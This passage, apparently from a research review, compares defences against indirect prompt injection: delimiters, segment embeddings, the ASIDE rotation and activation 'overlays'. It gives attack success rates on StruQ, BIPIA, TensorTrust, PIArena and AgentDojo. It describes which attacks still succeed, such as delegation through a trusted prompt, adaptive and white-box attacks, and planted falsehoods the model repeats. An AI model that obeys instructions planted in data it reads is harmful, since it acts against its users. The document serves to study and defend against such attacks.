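An attacker who learns the delimiter can imitate it, so Hines and colleagues recommend choosing a new random symbol for each request. They compare the problem to early telephone networks, which carried control tones on the same line as voices, and callers learned to imitate the tones. Later networks moved the control signals to a separate channel, but Hines and colleagues saw no straightforward way to do that in a language model.

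### Marks added to every token

Other researchers have tried to build something like a separate channel. Before its first layer, a model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that is normally the same whoever wrote the token. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, add a second list to it:

input = e(token) + s(role)

Here s is one of four learned vectors, one each for system text, user text, data and the model's own output. The software assigns each piece of text's role, so nothing an attacker writes can change it. Wu and colleagues argue that delimiters mark only a few tokens, and that their signal probably fades over a long document.

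They fine-tuned Llama-2-13B either on ordinary examples or on examples that included planted instructions. The table gives the average success rate of four kinds of attack.

| Training examples | Position of planted text | Plain text labels | Special delimiters | Segment embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | End of the data | 49.2% | 49.4% | 33.7% |
| Ordinary | Both ends | 52.9% | 49.3% | 38.9% |
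| With attacks | End of the data | 7.7% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| With attacks | Both ends | 19.5% | 17.1% | 9.7% |

The gain after ordinary training supports the perception account, because those examples contained no attacks that could have taught the model to resist planted instructions. But training on attacks helped far more than the new embeddings did. After that training, the embeddings helped mainly when planted text appeared in a position the training had not covered. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method offers limited protection against adaptive attacks.

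In *ASIDE*, Zverev and colleagues rotate the embeddings of data tokens instead of adding to them. They take the numbers in pairs and turn each pair by 90 degrees:

(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, …) → (−x₂, x₁, −x₄, x₃, …)

The pair (3, 1), for example, becomes (−1, 3). The rotation preserves the length of every embedding and the angles between data tokens, so the relationships between words stay the same. Each word's data embedding is at right angles to its instruction embedding. The rotation has no learned parameters, but the model needs fine-tuning to use it.

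Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned six base models with the rotation on about 52,000 ordinary instructions, with no attacks, and compared them with the same models trained with special delimiters. The rotation raised scores by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points on the group's own test of separation, described earlier. Both versions had a prompt stating which part was data, so that statement can't explain the difference.

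The rotation also reduced attack success rates. The average fell from 45.6% to 28.1% on attacks taken from StruQ, and from 14.7% to 4.9% on text tasks from BIPIA, a benchmark introduced by Yi, Xie and colleagues (2023) in *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models*. Segment embeddings did little better than delimiters in this comparison, so Wu and colleagues' gains did not carry over to a different set of models.

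The most useful experiment for the perception account changed only how the planted text was marked. In 1,000 cases, Zverev and colleagues gave the planted words ordinary instruction embeddings and left the other rotated embeddings unchanged. The fine-tuned model then obeyed the planted text almost twice as often. Since the wording of the prompt was the same, the marking must have affected obedience.

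It is less clear what that signal represents. During fine-tuning, rotated text was always data to process, so the model may have learned not to follow instructions in rotated text as much as it learned that the text came from a different source.

### When the source is clear and the attack still works

To see whether the rotation makes roles clearer inside a model, Zverev and colleagues trained linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B to tell instruction tokens from data tokens. Half the examples had a real instruction in the data, so wording was a poor guide. With the rotation, the probe was 100% accurate from the start of processing, while the version with delimiters needed several layers to separate the two. With segment embeddings, the probe also began at 100%, but the advantage mostly disappeared in later layers.

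On this same model, the rotation cut the success rate of attacks on BIPIA's text tasks from 13.6% to 4.1%, but that of StruQ's attacks only from 43.3% to 41.3%. StruQ's attacks still often succeeded even though the role of each token was about as easy to read as it could be, which is what the authority account predicts. Similarly, adaptive attacks defeated StruQ's own delimiters even though outsiders could not write them.

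A defender of the perception account can reply that a probe may detect a signal that the model hardly uses. Zverev and colleagues have some evidence for this. They found a direction in Llama-3.1-8B's activations that distinguishes instructions from other text. With delimiters, 39% of planted tokens activated it, and with the rotation 15% still did. Some planted words therefore registered as instructions even though their embeddings marked them as data. The model could still be misperceiving those words, but it could also be classifying them correctly, because the planted text is an instruction, though not one the model should follow.

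### An annotation outside the text

*Semantic Overlays*, by Joshua Penman, leaves both the text and the model's weights alone. The software records which stretch of the input is untrusted, and small trained networks then adjust the model's activations at those tokens:

h ← h + W_out (SiLU(W_g n(h)) ⊙ W_in n(h))

Here h is the list of activations at one token and n(h) is the same list rescaled to a standard size. The three W's are learned matrices, ⊙ multiplies two lists number by number, and SiLU is a smooth function that mostly suppresses negative values. The size and direction of the adjustment therefore depend on the activations. The adjustment applies only to marked tokens, at every layer except the first.

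To train the overlay, Penman planted instructions in passages. The training target was the original model's answer to the same passage without those instructions, so the mark came to mean "do not execute instructions in this span". The table compares the overlay with other methods on Qwen3.5-9B. "Separation" is the score on the test from Zverev's group. "Questions answered" is the share of that test's extra questions that the model answers when they are among its instructions. The last two columns are attack success rates.

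| Method | Separation | Questions answered | TensorTrust hijacking | AlpacaFarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | 92.5% | 35.3% | 99.0% |
| Delimiters and a prompt | 47.9% | 93.6% | 34.5% | 84.1% |
| Fine-tuning, no mark | 97.8% | 63.8% | 11.6% | 14.4% |
| Fine-tuning, special delimiters | 98.1% | 68.4% | 7.7% | 0.0% |
| Overlay | 98.8% | 93.1% | 6.4% | 0.5% |

The overlay also reduced successful injections on AgentDojo from 12.8% to zero, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell by only one point. The model could still read the marked text, so unreadability can't explain these results. When asked to quote 500 marked passages, it reproduced every one exactly, slightly better than without the mark. In long prompts, however, marking the passage that contained the answer lowered accuracy by about eight points.

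Fine-tuning without any mark gave almost the same separation as the overlay, but the model also ignored many legitimate instructions. The overlay let the model ignore planted questions while still answering the user's, and the model's signal-detection sensitivity (d′) rose from about 0.9 to 3.7.

That rise is weak evidence that the model has become better at telling sources apart. The software decides which words to mark, and the adjustment directly changes only those words, so the model treats its real instructions much as it did before. Penman also tried adding a fixed learned vector to the marked tokens at each layer, which gave 98.4% separation. Simply making the model less likely to act on marked text seems to be enough to produce most of the effect.

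### What gets past the overlay

Penman had another language model attack an early version of the overlay, after telling it what the overlay did and which text it covered. In 222 attempts, none of its direct claims of authority worked. Every successful attack involved a trusted prompt that explicitly asked the target model to use the document as instructions, and the model then followed the steps in it despite the mark.

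Following the steps may be right in such a case of delegation, but the result still helps show how the mark works. The overlay had removed the model's default willingness to act on the marked steps, which is a change in deference. It had not hidden that they were instructions, since the model could evidently find them, recognise them as steps and carry them out.

The mark did not help the model work out the limits of the delegation. In one test, the developer told the model to follow the document's procedure but never to produce a certain phrase, which the procedure would have produced. Across six nearly identical versions, the model resolved this conflict one way four times and the other way twice.

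Other attacks worked without any delegation. On PIArena, a benchmark of realistic injections in retrieved passages, an attacker model that kept revising its text succeeded in 10.8% of 400 cases, compared with 97% without the overlay. Attackers with access to the model's weights succeeded on 72% of 50 items, and on 14% after further training of the overlay. In at least one of the PIArena successes, the planted text stated a falsehood but gave no instruction, and the model repeated the falsehood. Even when a mark stops a model from following instructions in a passage, the model may still accept the passage's false claims.

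### Errors in the tests

Penman also found faults in the benchmarks by running test items with no injection and checking whether the scoring still recorded one. In the separation test, the scoring program searched for the expected answer anywhere in the output, so "cat" matched "indicates". Correcting this raised the overlay's separation from 97.2% to 98.8% and the undefended model's from 24.0% to 24.3%.

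The problems with TensorTrust, a set of attacks on prompts that guard a secret code, were more serious. Zverev and colleagues' version of the test could not include defensive text after the attacker's message, so it dropped 78% of the cases. In about a third of the remaining cases, the prompt never stated the code, so the model could not reliably recognise a legitimate user. Some codes also do not satisfy the rules in their own prompts. Penman restored the missing cases and judged legitimate access only on cases where the undefended model accepted the real code.

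On PIArena, the judging model sometimes counted an attack as successful when the response didn't mention the planted task. A second judge confirmed only 33 of the 69 successes first recorded against the overlay. Penman then continued the attacks on all unconfirmed cases, which produced the 10.8% figure.

These corrections mostly favour Penman's own method, but they are too small to explain its advantage. On Zverev and colleagues' original TensorTrust cases and scoring, the overlay reduced the attack success rate from 50.9% to 8.5%. The rotation's largest reduction, on a different model, was from 49.9% to 36.6%.

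### A control that would separate the effects

When marking untrusted text works, the mark may be making the source clearer, acting as a warning, or making a command harder to follow. Spotlighting may do all three. The overlay preserves the text, but Penman trained it to prevent obedience, so its success does not show that the model had been confused about the source. The reminders that Dong and colleagues attached to tool results are ambiguous too, because they gave the model both a source and a rule.

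Researchers could separate these effects by adding them one at a time. The same planted command would appear in every condition, with a mark of the same kind:

| Condition | What it adds | What a fall in attack success would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Everything marked, including the user's request | Any difficulty in reading marked text | The command has become harder to follow |
| Only the webpage marked, with the mark described as formatting | A visible boundary | The model had been confusing the two texts |
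| The same, with the mark described as showing text from a webpage | The name of the source | The model had not known the source |
| The same, with a rule against obeying marked text | A limit on authority | The model had known the source but deferred to it |

A neutral mark might still work as a warning, because models may have learned to distrust text that looks unusual. To check, researchers could reverse the second condition by marking the user's request and leaving the webpage plain, which would keep the boundary just as visible. If attacks became less successful only when the webpage was marked, the mark would be making the model distrust the webpage's text as well as separating it from the user's request. Researchers would also need to measure how often the model follows the user's instructions, and to ask it who made the planted request.

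None of these marking studies ran such a control. Hines and colleagues tested the rule without the mark, but not the reverse. Zverev and colleagues came closest when they switched the embeddings of the planted words, but training had already given their mark a meaning.

Penman has built marks that would suit the experiment. In a separate test, he trained overlays to represent visual qualities such as "underlined in blue", which don't suggest distrust and leave the words unchanged. The model repeated exactly the words with a given mark 99.5% of the time. Penman did not test these marks against injections. If a model could correctly identify blue underlining as the mark for webpage text, could repeat exactly the underlined words, and still uploaded the password file, misperceiving the source would be an unlikely explanation.
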